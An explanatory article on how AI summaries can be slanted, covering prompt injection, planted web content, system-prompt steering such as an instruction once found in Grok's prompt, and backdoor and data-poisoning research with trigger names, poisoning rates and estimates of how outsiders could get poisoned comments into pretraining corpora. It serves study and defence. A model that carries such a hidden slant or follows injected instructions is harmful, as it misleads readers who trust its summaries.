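# Synthesis manipulation: how AI summaries can be steered through training data, model biases and prompts

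## What is synthesis manipulation, and at which points can a summary be steered?

An AI summariser is a system, usually a large language model (LLM), that condenses one or more texts into a shorter one. Search engines show AI summaries above their results, meeting software turns transcripts into minutes, online shops condense reviews into a paragraph, and some public bodies use summarisers on comments from citizens. Synthesis manipulation means deliberately shaping a summariser's output so that it favours someone's interest while still reading as a normal summary. The manipulator aims for a slant, which is a consistent tilt in what the summary includes, how much weight it gives each part, or how it is worded.

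Such summaries already have a very large audience. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a February 2026 survey of 5,119 people, found that 60% of US adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results. Google's version, AI Overviews, had passed 2.5 billion monthly users by May 2026, according to the company's chief executive (Pichai (2026), in *I/O 2026*). Both figures measure exposure rather than trust, since Pew asked whether people ever read these summaries and a monthly user may have barely glanced at one.

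### How a summariser works

A developer trains the language model in two steps. In pretraining, the model processes an enormous body of text, and many small numerical adjustments make it better at predicting missing or upcoming words. This gives it a general command of language. Fine-tuning then trains it on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as articles paired with good summaries or answers that human raters preferred, so that it learns to produce a tidy summary when asked. Any bias introduced in either step is present in every product that uses the model.

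The remaining steps happen each time a system writes a summary. A meeting notetaker already has its transcript, but a search assistant must first find its sources through retrieval, the step in which a system fetches documents, often from the live web, for the model to read before it answers. Combining retrieval with text generation in this way is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Deep research agents, the most elaborate systems of this kind, repeat retrieval tens or hundreds of times and then write a long report with citations. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the work of these agents into retrieval, planning (splitting the question up and deciding what to look for next), evidence integration (sorting the documents found and judging which are reliable) and report generation. It separates retrieval from integration because fetching a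 bad page is a different failure from relying on it. During planning, the next search depends on what the agent has already read, so one early page can change which pages the agent fetches later.

The model receives the sources, the user's request and a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the operator writes and readers seldom see. These instructions might ask for five neutral bullet points or a particular order of topics. All of this reaches the model as one stretch of text. This makes prompt injection possible, where a sentence inside a document acts as an instruction when it should only be material to summarise.

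A summary can also be steered when the output is produced. In *Neural Text Summarization*, Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues (2019) distinguish extractive summarisation, in which the system copies the most important fragments from the source, from abstractive summarisation, in which it paraphrases them. LLMs mostly paraphrase. They write a word or part of a word at a time, choosing among likely continuations, so the same sources and prompt can yield a somewhat different summary on the next run. Someone slanting a purely extractive summary can control only which sentences appear and in what order, whereas in an abstractive summary they can also influence every word.

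### One text, many acceptable summaries

A summary can be slanted and still accurate, because a text can have many acceptable summaries. *Spinning Sequence-to-Sequence Models with Meta-Backdoors* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2021) presents an attack based on this fact, in which a model is trained to summarise favourably whenever a chosen name appears. An input text *x* has a set *Y* of acceptable summaries, and the manipulator wants a member of *Y* that also meets a second condition, such as a positive tone. When a program labels an email as spam or not spam, *Y* has only one member, so a manipulated label is wrong and anyone who knows the right one can catch it.

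*Y* is very large, judging by how little people agree on what matters in a text. Kryściński and colleagues gave 100 news articles, averaging 16.6 sentences, to human annotators, who each wrote a summary and highlighted the sentences they had drawn on. On average, 5.4 sentences per article were picked by at least one of five annotators, but only 0.6 were picked by three or more, and 0.03 by all five. Counting exact sentences probably overstates the disagreement, since the annotators did identify the same main topics. When the researchers instead asked for summaries that answered three set questions, the number of sentences picked by three or more annotators more than doubled, to 1.4. A question fixed in advance narrows the choice of what to include, so whoever sets the question has considerable influence over the summary.

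A user can choose the slant of an LLM's summary with a few words in the prompt. *Left, Right, or Center?* (2026) gave models the heading and text of a news item, named a target political perspective, and asked for a short summary from that perspective. Changing only the named perspective is enough to get a different summary of the same article.

### Selection, weight and wording

Selection determines which facts get into the summary. Readers can't easily detect a slanted selection from the summary alone, because an omission leaves no passage to inspect. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) point out in *COVERAGE-TRACE* that the source may support every sentence of a summary that still lacks a decision or a qualification the reader needed. A system prompt can steer selection. In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, noticed an instruction in its system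 prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation", as Fortune (2025) reported. An xAI cofounder said that an employee had added it without asking anyone, thinking it would help, and the company removed it. The instruction excluded a class of sources without asking for any false statement, and users found it only because xAI lets people see Grok's system prompts.

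Weight is the relative prominence a summary gives to the points it includes, such as which comes first and which gets a full sentence rather than half a clause. In a summary of opinions, the weight of each opinion can be judged by how many people hold it. *REFER* (2025), a method for summarising opinions, uses this standard. One component works out how often each opinion occurs in the source, another compares the draft summary with those frequencies, and a last one revises the draft where they differ. Court judgments and medical reports have no such count, so the proper weight of each point is a matter of judgement.

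A summary can have its facts and proportions right and still be slanted by its wording. For example, the same letter to the council can be called a question, a concern or a protest. LLMs shift the tone of their sources even when nobody wants them to. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on news interviews and Amazon reviews, and found that the sentiment of the summary differed from that of the source in about 22% of cases. With the reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral. The models, which included GPT-3.5, are long out of date, so the figure is only of historical interest. But a manipulator can still exploit tone, because a reader who sees only the summary can't compare it with the original.

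### Three true summaries of a car-free street

Suppose a town proposes to close a street to cars and receives 100 comments. Of these, 55 are for the plan, 40 are against and 5 are unsure. Among the 40 opponents are 25 traders worried about deliveries. One summary might run:

> Most people who commented support the car-free street. Supporters outnumber opponents by a clear margin. Some traders mentioned deliveries.

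Another:

> Traders are worried about what the car-free street would mean for deliveries, and 25 of them wrote in to oppose it. Another 15 people objected. Altogether, nearly half of the comments did not back the plan.

And another:

> Opinion on the car-free street is divided. Many people wrote in support, many wrote against, and some have yet to make up their minds. Deliveries are the main worry among opponents.

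Every sentence in all three is true, but a councillor who read only the first would probably go ahead, one who read only the second would expect trouble from the shops, and one who read only the third might order another round of consultation.

The first summary leaves out how many people objected and reduces 25 worried traders to "some" who "mentioned" something. The second opens with a quarter of the comments and never states that 55 people were in favour. Its phrase "did not back" also groups the 5 undecided people with the opponents. The third looks the most even-handed, but it steers readers by omitting the numbers, since "many" could mean 55 or 40. A frequency check of the kind REFER performs should catch the second version easily. It would be less useful for the third, which contains hardly any proportions to compare.

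One sentence could have given all the figures in this example. Real consultations are seldom that simple, because comments run to several pages and support one half of a plan while rejecting the other, and a person or a model has to decide which of them count as "against".

### Who can reach which point

Different people can influence different stages of this process, and the access they need ranges from control of a web page to control of the training run.

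| Who | What they can reach | Access needed | Who would be affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web authors | The pages that retrieval brings in | A page of their own, or the ability to edit a much-read one such as a forum thread | Anyone whose question leads the system to that page |
| Participants: people in a meeting, product reviewers, consultation respondents | The source material itself | A seat in the meeting or a submission form | Readers of that one summary |
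| Data suppliers | Pretraining or fine-tuning data | Text that a developer scrapes, buys or accepts for training | Users of every product that runs on the model, perhaps only on certain topics |
| The organisation running the summariser | The system prompt, the choice of sources, the choice of which output to publish | Ordinary control of its own system | Everyone who uses the service or reads what it publishes |
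| The model developer | Pretraining, fine-tuning and the model's default behaviour | Control of the training process | Users of every product that runs on the model |

Web authors can publish planted content, which is text intended for a summariser to retrieve and repeat. Data suppliers can use data poisoning, which means adding text to the training data to change how the finished model behaves. This may create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that occurs only when the input contains a particular word or topic, called the trigger. An organisation with its own summariser can steer summaries without either method, by trying different instructions and keeping the one whose output it likes. This is called prompt search.

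Participants have the easiest access to what a summariser reads, but they can influence the fewest summaries. In *Manipulating the Meeting Notetaker*, Evron and Schneier (2025) expect people in meetings to start phrasing and timing their remarks so that the AI notetaker records their version of events. They base this forecast on research into how summarisers behave and report no measured case from a real meeting. The stakes can still be high, because a single set of minutes can settle who promised what.

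Researchers have studied some of these positions more than others. Luo and colleagues grade attackers by what they control, with separate levels for publishing pages, editing other people's pages, controlling slots in the search results and running the supply chain of search services and crawlers. In 23 of the 34 studies they reviewed, the attacker can only publish pages. Three studies cover an attacker who edits existing pages, and none covers one inside the supply chain. The review leaves out poisoned training data, which has a literature of its own. For systems that search the web, most of the evidence therefore concerns attackers with the access that is easiest to get, and the shortage of studies on other attackers does not show that these systems are safe from them.

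### Honest error and overt disinformation

AI summarisers make mistakes even when nobody is trying to steer them. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, collected 41,331 summaries of US news articles from the AI features in Chrome, Edge and Comet, and had an LLM check each sentence against the article. On average, the article supported 82.8% of the sentences in a summary and contradicted 2.5%; the remaining 14.7% could not be verified from it. The team read 90 of the summaries closely and found that most of the inaccuracies were loose paraphrase or added background, and that outright invention was rare. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), which compared human and LLM summaries, found errors especially in claims that need reasoning or synthesis beyond the source text.

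Random mistakes are easy to tell from manipulation in principle, because they point in no particular direction. Unintended slant is harder to distinguish from it. In the browser audit, summaries toned down the favour in 41.2% of articles favourable to the Republicans, but toned down the hostility in only 22.6% of articles hostile to them. Xia and colleagues suspect that the gap comes from how the articles themselves express praise and hostility, though someone who wanted to hurt the party could have produced the same numbers on purpose. A consistent tilt is therefore a reason to investigate, but a charge of manipulation needs further evidence, such as an instruction in a prompt, a page written for the purpose or tampered training data.

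Unlike synthesis manipulation, overt disinformation makes false claims that a critic can disprove. The Cipher Brief's *AI Summaries Are Susceptible to Manipulation*, an opinion piece, describes Storm-1516, a Russian operation to which Bloomberg has traced more than 190 false stories since 2023. A typical story starts with a fake witness, often in an AI-generated video, and a reporter can discredit it by showing that the witness does not exist. The second summary of the car-free street contains no such fabrication. The two practices can overlap, however. If enough sites repeat an invented story, a summariser may include it in a neutral-sounding synthesis.

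### What researchers call it

"Synthesis manipulation" is not a settled term. Most of the relevant work uses narrower terms, each tied to one method or point of access. Generative engine optimisation (GEO) means writing and placing web content so that AI answers cite it or name its subject. Evron and Schneier, who also mention "large-language model optimization", coin "AI summarization optimization" for steering AI summaries of meetings. Security researchers write about RAG poisoning. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses "knowledge poisoning" for inserting malicious material into a system's store of documents before retrieval. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call a slant trained into the model "model spinning", and writers on propaganda use "grooming" for attempts to fill the web with material that AI systems will absorb.

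The names also differ in scope. Prompt injection, by definition, involves an instruction, whereas Luo and colleagues stress that a page can sway a report without containing any instruction, or even any false claim. GEO covers both ordinary marketing and abuse, with no sharp line between them. Measures of success vary as well. Luo and colleagues counted more than ten incompatible ones across their 34 studies, including how often a system cites the planted source, how often it endorses the claim and how far a product climbs in a ranking. A 40% success rate reported under one name may therefore not be comparable to the same rate under another.

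## How does poisoned training data give a summariser a hidden slant?

The idea goes back to model spinning, an attack that makes a summariser's output favourable whenever a chosen name appears. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov first described it in July 2021 and developed it further in *Spinning Language Models* (2021).

A spun summary has to meet an extra condition, which Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call the meta-task. In most of their experiments the condition was positive sentiment, but they also trained models to write summaries that were insulting or that implied a given claim. The trigger is an ordinary name, so the attacker doesn't need to alter the articles. A journalist who doesn't know about the attack activates it by mentioning the name.

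### Adding a second objective

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a summariser to spin its summaries by having a second model, a sentiment classifier, grade them during training. This avoided two problems with the more obvious method, which is to fine-tune the summariser on articles about the chosen person or product, each paired with a flattering summary. In 2021 someone would have had to write those summaries by hand, and a new politician or product might not have had any articles yet.

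They started with ordinary articles, each paired with a human-written reference summary that the model learns to imitate. They copied each pair and, in the copy, replaced a name that appeared in both the article and the summary with the trigger. This did not make the reference summary any more positive, so all the pressure towards a positive tone came from the classifier, which graded what the summariser wrote about the copied article.

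The two models were hard to connect because the classifier reads words, whereas a summariser in training produces a probability for every word in its vocabulary at each position in the summary. If the program gave the classifier only the most likely word, it could no longer calculate how a small change to the summariser would alter the classifier's output, and training depends on that calculation. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov therefore gave the classifier a blend of all the words, weighted by their probabilities, which they call a pseudo-word. The classifier stays fixed, and training uses its output to adjust the summariser. This shifts the summariser's word choices broadly instead of teaching it a few stock compliments, so the summary can still fit the article.

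Training works by reducing a number called the loss, which measures how far the model's output is from what the trainer wants. In slightly simplified notation, the loss for a spun model is:

$$\ell = \alpha\,S(x,y) + (1-\alpha)\,M(x^*,z) + \frac{\alpha\,S(x^*,\tilde{y}) + (1-\alpha)\,M(x,\bar{z})}{c}$$

Here $\ell$ is the total loss, $x$ is an article and $y$ its reference summary, while $x^*$ and $\tilde{y}$ are the copies that contain the trigger. The label $z$ is the verdict the attacker wants from the classifier, such as "positive", and $\bar{z}$ is the opposite verdict. The summarisation error $S$ measures how much the model's output for the given article differs from the given reference summary. The meta-task error $M$ measures how far the classifier's verdict on that output is from the given label. The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two tasks, and the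 constant $c$ reduces the weight of the two terms it divides. In the main summarisation experiments, $c$ was 4 and an algorithm chose $\alpha$.

The first two terms reward good summaries of ordinary articles and positive summaries of articles with the trigger. The two terms in the fraction keep the attack hidden. One rewards accuracy on articles with the trigger, and the other pushes summaries of ordinary articles towards the opposite sentiment, so that the positive tone doesn't spread to them. When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov removed both by making $c$ infinite, the classifier rated 99.5% of the summaries of trigger articles positive, but the model had stopped summarising, and its output had almost no words in common with the reference summaries.

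### What the spun summaries looked like

The main experiment used BART, a 2019 model with 140 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and XSum, a collection of BBC articles with very short summaries. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov measured quality with ROUGE, the standard score for summarisation, which counts overlaps between a model's summary and a human-written reference. ROUGE-1 compares single words, ROUGE-2 compares pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest matching sequence. Each score runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of the model's summary that occurs in the reference with the share of the reference that occurs in the model's summary.

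Suppose the reference reads "Residents oppose the street plan" and the model writes "Residents support the street plan". Four of the five words in each sentence appear in the other, so ROUGE-1 is 80, although the summary reverses the residents' position.

On XSum the trigger cost the spun model 1.5 points of ROUGE-1 compared with a clean model, and the share of positive summaries rose by 24 percentage points. Results on other collections varied a great deal:

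| Texts | ROUGE-1, clean model | ROUGE-1, spun, no trigger | ROUGE-1, spun, trigger | Positive, clean model | Positive, spun, no trigger | Positive, spun, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum (BBC news) | 41.7 | 41.9 | 40.2 | 41.2% | 40.3% | 65.3% |
| CNN/DailyMail (news) | 42.2 | 42.1 | 40.8 | 42.7% | 40.2% | 54.3% |
| SAMSum (dialogues) | 48.0 | 49.0 | 46.5 | 52.3% | 50.7% | 75.8% |
| BIGPATENT (patents) | 40.1 | 39.4 | 39.9 | 83.6% | 44.3% | 91.7% |
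| Newsroom (38 publishers) | 38.6 | 38.6 | 35.0 | 48.9% | 48.4% | 51.3% |

The attack barely worked on Newsroom. On patents, anyone with a clean model for comparison could easily spot it, because summaries without the trigger became far less positive. This is probably due to the term that pushes those summaries towards the opposite sentiment, since most patent summaries were already positive.

The results also depended on the trigger name. Across 15 further triggers on XSum, the share of positive summaries ranged from 49.6% for "David Attenborough" to 70.7% for "Mozilla". For three made-up names, the share was 62.8% to 69.1%, so an attacker could prepare a slant for a product nobody has written about yet.

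Even on XSum, about a third of the summaries with the trigger were not positive. Some news can't be summarised both coherently and cheerfully, and the effect also depended on where the name appeared in the article. The figures also have a weakness, because the classifier used to measure sentiment was the one used to train the summariser, and it had itself been trained on Yelp reviews. A summary can score as positive on such a classifier without sounding favourable to a reader. In one example, the clean model's summary said that a lion had escaped from a South African national park, and the spun model's summary called it "a badass lion". Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov left tests on human readers to future work.

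Other examples come closer to what a press office might write. In the clean summary of a flood in Bavaria, about 1,000 people were evacuated from their homes, while in the spun one firefighters rescued four farmers. Spinning could also produce errors. The clean summary of a takeover by Michelin gave the price as undisclosed, but the spun one gave it as £1.5bn, so at least one must be wrong.

### Why standard quality scores miss the attack

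A developer usually tests a summariser on a general collection of texts and looks at the average score. If one article in a hundred contains the trigger and its score drops by 1.5 points, the average falls by 0.015. The backdoor would be almost invisible in that average even if the score measured slant perfectly.

ROUGE doesn't measure slant. The clean model's summary of the lion story had a ROUGE-1 score of 47.6, and the "badass" version scored 48.5. The summary from a model trained to be insulting described the lion as "lazy" and scored 56.2, because the rest of the sentence was closer to the reference.

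Newer scores such as BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words instead of requiring exact matches, share some of this weakness. *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* (2025) tested both scores on summaries of political perspectives and found only moderate correlations, between about 0.38 and 0.53, with how well the summaries covered the source's points and stayed faithful to them. Standard evaluations also largely ignore framing, meaning how selection and emphasis shape the reader's interpretation, as Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) point out in *Frame In, Frame Out*. They compared news summaries by 27 models with human-written ones and found that the models' summaries often contained more framing. A modest slant planted on purpose would be hard to distinguish from this accidental framing.

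An LLM that grades the text can detect poisoning better if the text covers the targeted topic. Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, poisoned a chatbot so that it wrote negatively about Joe Biden. On requests about Biden, GPT-4 gave the clean model's answers 7.3 out of ten and the poisoned model's 5.3. On general requests the marks were 5.1 and 5.0. The grader detected the damage, but a developer would have had to think of testing requests about Biden.

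### Poisoning the most influential examples

An attacker who can alter only part of a dataset might want to know which examples matter most. An influence function estimates how a model's behaviour would change if one training example counted slightly more or less. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, use the standard formula, which for a training example $e$ can be written:

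$$I_f(e) = -\nabla_\theta f(\theta)^{\top} H_\theta^{-1} \nabla_\theta L(e,\theta)$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $f(\theta)$ measures the behaviour of interest, and $L(e,\theta)$ is the model's loss on the example. Each gradient, written $\nabla_\theta$, describes how a quantity changes as the parameters change. The matrix $H_\theta$, called the Hessian, describes the curvature of the training loss, and its inverse $H_\theta^{-1}$ converts the example's gradient into an estimate of how far the parameters would move. The superscript $\top$ marks the transpose, which makes the product a single number. A positive result means that giving the example more weight should strengthen the behaviour. Inverting the Hessian of a large model takes a great deal of computation, so researchers use approximations.

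Thota and Nilizadeh (2024), in *Attacks against Abstractive Text Summarization Models through Lead Bias and Influence Functions*, applied the method to BART, T5 and Pegasus. The paper also has a separate experiment on tampering with a document's opening sentences. They fine-tuned each model on 2,000 examples from either Multi-News, where several news articles share one summary, or Multi-XScience, a set of scientific texts. They then ranked the examples by influence, used GPT-3.5 to invert the sentiment of the top examples' reference summaries, and trained the models again, leaving the source documents unchanged. They poisoned between 50 and 1,000 examples (2.5% to 50%).

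Poisoning 5% of the training examples changed the summaries slightly, and poisoning 30% strongly skewed all three models. The poisoned data also worked on models other than the one used to select it. Thota and Nilizadeh selected the news examples with BART and trained T5 on them. Poisoning 10% of the data inverted the sentiment of 23% of summaries, and poisoning 20% inverted 80%. With the scientific texts, poisoning 10% inverted only 9% of summaries.

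These are large shares, and the attack has no trigger, so every user would encounter the damage. The attack is also crude. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026), which is mainly about repairing poisoned summarisers, reports a similar experiment with 10% poisoned news data. In one summary, earthquake victims are "enjoying outdoor camping experiences", a distortion that a reader who knows anything about the earthquake would notice.

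More surprisingly, the summaries also shifted from abstractive to extractive. From a poisoned share of 7.5% for BART and 10% for the other two models, the summaries began to copy sentences from the sources instead of paraphrasing them. Thota and Nilizadeh do not explain this shift, which seems inconsistent with the inverted sentiment because an exact copy has the same sentiment as the original. However, they measured copying by the similarity between each summary sentence and the closest source sentence, and a sentence that changes only one decisive word can still score very high. Some of the apparent copying may therefore be near-copies with the opposite meaning, which would be more deceptive than free paraphrase because so much of the wording is genuine.

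How much the influence functions contributed is unclear, since the main results include no comparison with randomly chosen examples. *Under the Influence* (2026), a controlled test of the method, found that its estimates often predicted the real effect of training data poorly. Luo, Wang and colleagues compared influential examples with random ones on four LLMs with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Giving influential examples more weight, or deleting them, had weak and inconsistent effects. But when they rewrote the responses in 2.5% of the fine-tuning data, influential examples changed the model's behaviour considerably more than random ones did. This supports the approach of Thota and Nilizadeh, who also rewrote responses. However, the newer test looked at whether models declined to answer unanswerable questions, and slant may work differently.

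### What has been shown on large language models

The spinning and sentiment-inversion figures above all come from models like BART, T5 and Pegasus, which date from 2019 and 2020 and have well under a billion parameters, so they aren't estimates for the LLMs that write summaries today. Research on LLMs has shown that much less poisoned data can be enough, though mostly in tasks other than summarising.

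Yan and colleagues poisoned Alpaca, a chatbot with 7 billion parameters and 52,000 fine-tuning examples. They replaced 52 of these examples, or 0.1%, with requests about Biden and subtly negative answers, written by another LLM. The share of negative answers about Biden rose from 0% to 40%. The topic itself was the trigger, so no special word was needed. With 1% poisoned data, negative answers about OpenAI rose from 6% to 72%, while those about abortion rose only from 10% to 32%. Yan and colleagues suspect that a subject with little coverage in the pretraining data is easier to slant, which would make new companies and little-known candidates the easiest targets. They also poisoned GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and 29% of its answers about Biden were negative, compared with 0.5% for a clean model.

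Larger models are vulnerable as well. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored LLMs with 1 to 70 billion parameters to test detection methods. Some of them write negatively about one famous person whenever that person is relevant. When asked about Tesla's factories, one such model brought up the owner's "erratic management style". For most of the models, 10% of the training data was poisoned, so the collection shows that the behaviour is possible at this scale but provides little evidence about the minimum amount of poisoned data needed.

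*Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to showing a hidden slant in summaries. In its main example, a model correctly summarises an angry review of a broken glass, then recommends a different shop. The task itself triggers the bias, so no name has to appear. Across the types of bias tested, 25 poisoned examples, or 0.25% of the fine-tuning data, led to biased responses 69.4% of the time on the targeted task. The researchers then used the poisoned model as a "teacher" whose answers trained a smaller "student" model, a process called distillation that is commonly used to make cheaper systems. The student was biased 76.9% of the time, although the attacker had not tampered with its training.

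Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost*, tested summarisers with up to 12 billion parameters, but changed the length of the summaries, not their slant. They poisoned 2% of the examples that asked for a brief summary. A harmless-looking phrase in the request then made summaries of court cases six to seven times longer, yet ROUGE, BERTScore and an LLM judge all rated them about as highly as normal long summaries. When the trigger was the word "briefly", many of its synonyms also set off the backdoor. Similarly, in the BART experiments, a model spun for "Twitter" reacted unusually strongly to "Facebook", so an attacker who wants to flatter one company may also flatter its competitors.

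None of these studies repeats the original BART experiment on an LLM by comparing the tone of news summaries with and without a trigger name. Each part of the attack works on modern models, so the combination would probably work too, but no one has measured how strong or subtle the resulting slant would be.

### How precisely an attacker can target one task

A poisoned model is harder to catch if it misbehaves on only one kind of request. Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *PoisonForge*, measured how narrowly poisoning could be targeted in 12 open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 1,000 clean examples from 20 tasks plus 10 poisoned examples from a target task, such as writing a poem from a title. The poisoned responses contained a chosen item, for instance the year 1997 or the name of a country. Sun and colleagues then counted how often the item appeared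 in new responses to the target task and to 50 unrelated tasks.

Eleven of the 12 models, each in its most vulnerable configuration, included the item in more than 70% of poems. The average over all configurations was 38.8%, and bigger models were no safer than smaller ones. Spillover averaged 0.47% and never exceeded 6.6%, and scores on standard ability tests moved by about one percentage point.

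The design of the poisoned examples mattered far more. Mentioning a fixed item five times in each example instead of once raised the success rate from 26.0% to 57.7%. Models could also learn a whole category, such as years. After seeing only seven different years in the poisoned examples, they used an average of 39, most of them new. This failed with people's names, and the models mostly repeated the two or three they had seen.

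PoisonForge did not include summarisation among its target tasks, and its results are mixed on how easily a summariser could be poisoned. Short outputs were easier to poison than long ones, with success falling from 33.7% at 100 words to 11.4% at 1,000 when each example contained a single mention. Summaries are short, which should help an attacker. But success also fell as the input grew, from 38.8% for poem titles of about 3 words to 12.3% for a task with inputs of about 56 words. A summariser's input may run to thousands of words, and it tightly limits what the summariser can plausibly write. Inserting a year into a poem is also a simpler goal than tilting an account of a dispute. PoisonForge therefore gives good evidence that poison can stay confined to one task, but much weaker evidence about how well it would slant a summary.

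The fine-tuning method also made a large difference. Most of the runs used LoRA, which saves computation by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. The average success rate was 43.1% with LoRA and 4.7% when Sun and colleagues updated all the parameters. They think full fine-tuning dilutes the poison. But the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, was ten times higher with LoRA, so the technique itself may explain only part of the gap.

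### How much access each attack needs

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's main attack requires control of the training process, because the attacker has to change the loss. Developers have that control, as do companies that train models for others. Developers can already slant a summariser through its system prompt, but users may get to read the prompt, as the Grok case showed. Yan and colleagues note that a developer might prefer a trained-in slant for this reason.

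Someone without that control could publish a spun model and hope that others build on it, but this worked poorly. After further training on clean data, such models produced positive summaries of trigger articles only 3.6 to 6.4 percentage points more often than a clean model did, compared with 24 points for the direct attack.

Contributing to a fine-tuning dataset is more promising for an attacker. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used a spun model to write about 80,000 slanted summaries, then mixed them into the clean training data so that they made up 28% of the total. A new model trained on the mixture gained 12.5 points, about half the effect of the direct attack. Later attacks on LLMs poisoned well under 1% of the training data, although the tasks differ too much for a strict comparison. The attacker's work has also become easier since 2021. The elaborate loss function avoided the need to write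 thousands of flattering summaries by hand, but an LLM can now write them on request. The attacker still has to get them into the dataset. Chaudhari and colleagues point to the contractors who write training examples, who often work remotely with little supervision and could pass off a slanted answer as a matter of style. An attacker could also publish a useful-looking dataset for others to download.

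Attackers with the least access can only publish text that a developer may later collect for pretraining. They can't pair articles with summaries of their choice in a fine-tuning set, and they don't know whether their text will pass the developer's filters. Small amounts of text can still matter. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) cites an experiment in which 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor regardless of the model's size, and *Small edits, large models* (2026) traces measurable changes in model behaviour to 125 Wikipedia edits by a group of volunteers.

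## Can an outsider get enough poisoned text into a model's training data?

The experiment with 250 documents in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an outsider may need to get very little text past a developer's filters, but it tested a simpler behaviour than a slant. The researchers wanted to know whether an attacker needs to poison a certain percentage of the training data or a certain number of documents.

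### How many documents a backdoor needs

The difference matters because developers train larger models on more text. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) let the attacker control 0.1% of the pretraining data in most of their tests. In a corpus of a trillion tokens (words or parts of words), that would be a billion poisoned tokens, which few outsiders could place.

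Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data. Each contained ordinary text, a trigger phrase and a run of random tokens, so that the model would learn to write gibberish after the trigger. They measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant the text was noticeably degraded.

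The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, even though the largest models had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The same number probably worked at every size because larger models learn more from each example, which roughly cancels out the dilution.

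The same pattern appeared when the team fine-tuned an existing 8-billion-parameter model to obey harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. In another test, a model learned to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text slowly weakened this behaviour. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the fine-tuning that turns a model into an assistant. They also leave open whether more complex behaviours need more poisoned documents.

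### From a comment box to the corpus

To have 250 documents in the final corpus, an outsider must publish many more. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Victoria Graf and colleagues estimated how many, for someone who posts comments on other people's websites. Their method, HALFLIFE, multiplies three probabilities:

$$P(\text{include}) = P(\text{injectable}) \times P(\text{captured} \mid \text{injectable}) \times P(\text{not filtered} \mid \text{captured, injectable})$$

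$P(\text{injectable})$ is the chance that a page lets outsiders add text. Graf and colleagues scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use to train models, and found comments on 3.4%.

$P(\text{captured} \mid \text{injectable})$ is the chance that a comment survives when software reduces the page to plain text and strips out menus and other clutter. The team replaced real comments in saved copies of the pages with short questions and answers, averaging 37.5 words, and 71.9% of these survived.

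The last factor is the chance of surviving the filters, for which they used those of Dolma 3, an open training corpus. Rules about matters such as length and repetition let through 28.8% of the pages. A check for English kept 40.4% of the remainder, and a quality classifier kept 47.1% of what was left, so 5.5% survived all the filters. The whole estimate is therefore:

$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

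About 0.13% of attempts would reach the corpus, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents in. Only about 6,500 of those pages would accept a comment. About 4,600 of the comments would survive text extraction, and about 250 would then pass the filters. An attacker who skipped pages without a comment section would have to post only about 6,500 times, which is well within the reach of automated commenting.

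Other details make the attack look harder. Only 23% of the pages with comments allowed posting without an account. An attacker who used only those pages would have to search more than 800,000 pages to find enough of them. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live websites, so they could not measure how many comments spam filters or moderators would stop. Commercial developers may also use different crawlers and stricter filters.

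The documents also differ in length. Those in the gibberish experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, whereas a 37-word comment has around 50, so 250 comments would contain only about 3% as much poisoned text. Neither team tested whether 250 texts that short would be enough.

Ordinary comments passed the filters slightly more often than the planted ones, at 7.2%. When an LLM revised the planted comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, their pass rate did not improve significantly. Wording made little difference, probably because the filters score whole pages, so whether a comment passes depends mostly on the rest of the page.

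### Why adverts failed and plain claims survived

Graf and colleagues found that buying advertisements, which could put text on thousands of pages, doesn't get that text into Common Crawl. They examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text adverts. Common Crawl saves a page's code without running the scripts that fetch adverts, so 92.9% of the slots were empty placeholders.

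The team then loaded 10,000 pages in a browser that ran the scripts. Most slots now filled, but usually with a separate document from an advertising server, whose text the browser keeps apart from the page itself. Another 5.6% of the adverts put text directly into the page, but it was automatic topic suggestions and stray code, not anything an advertiser had written. The analysis left out sponsored articles, which are usually part of a page's own text and may well survive.

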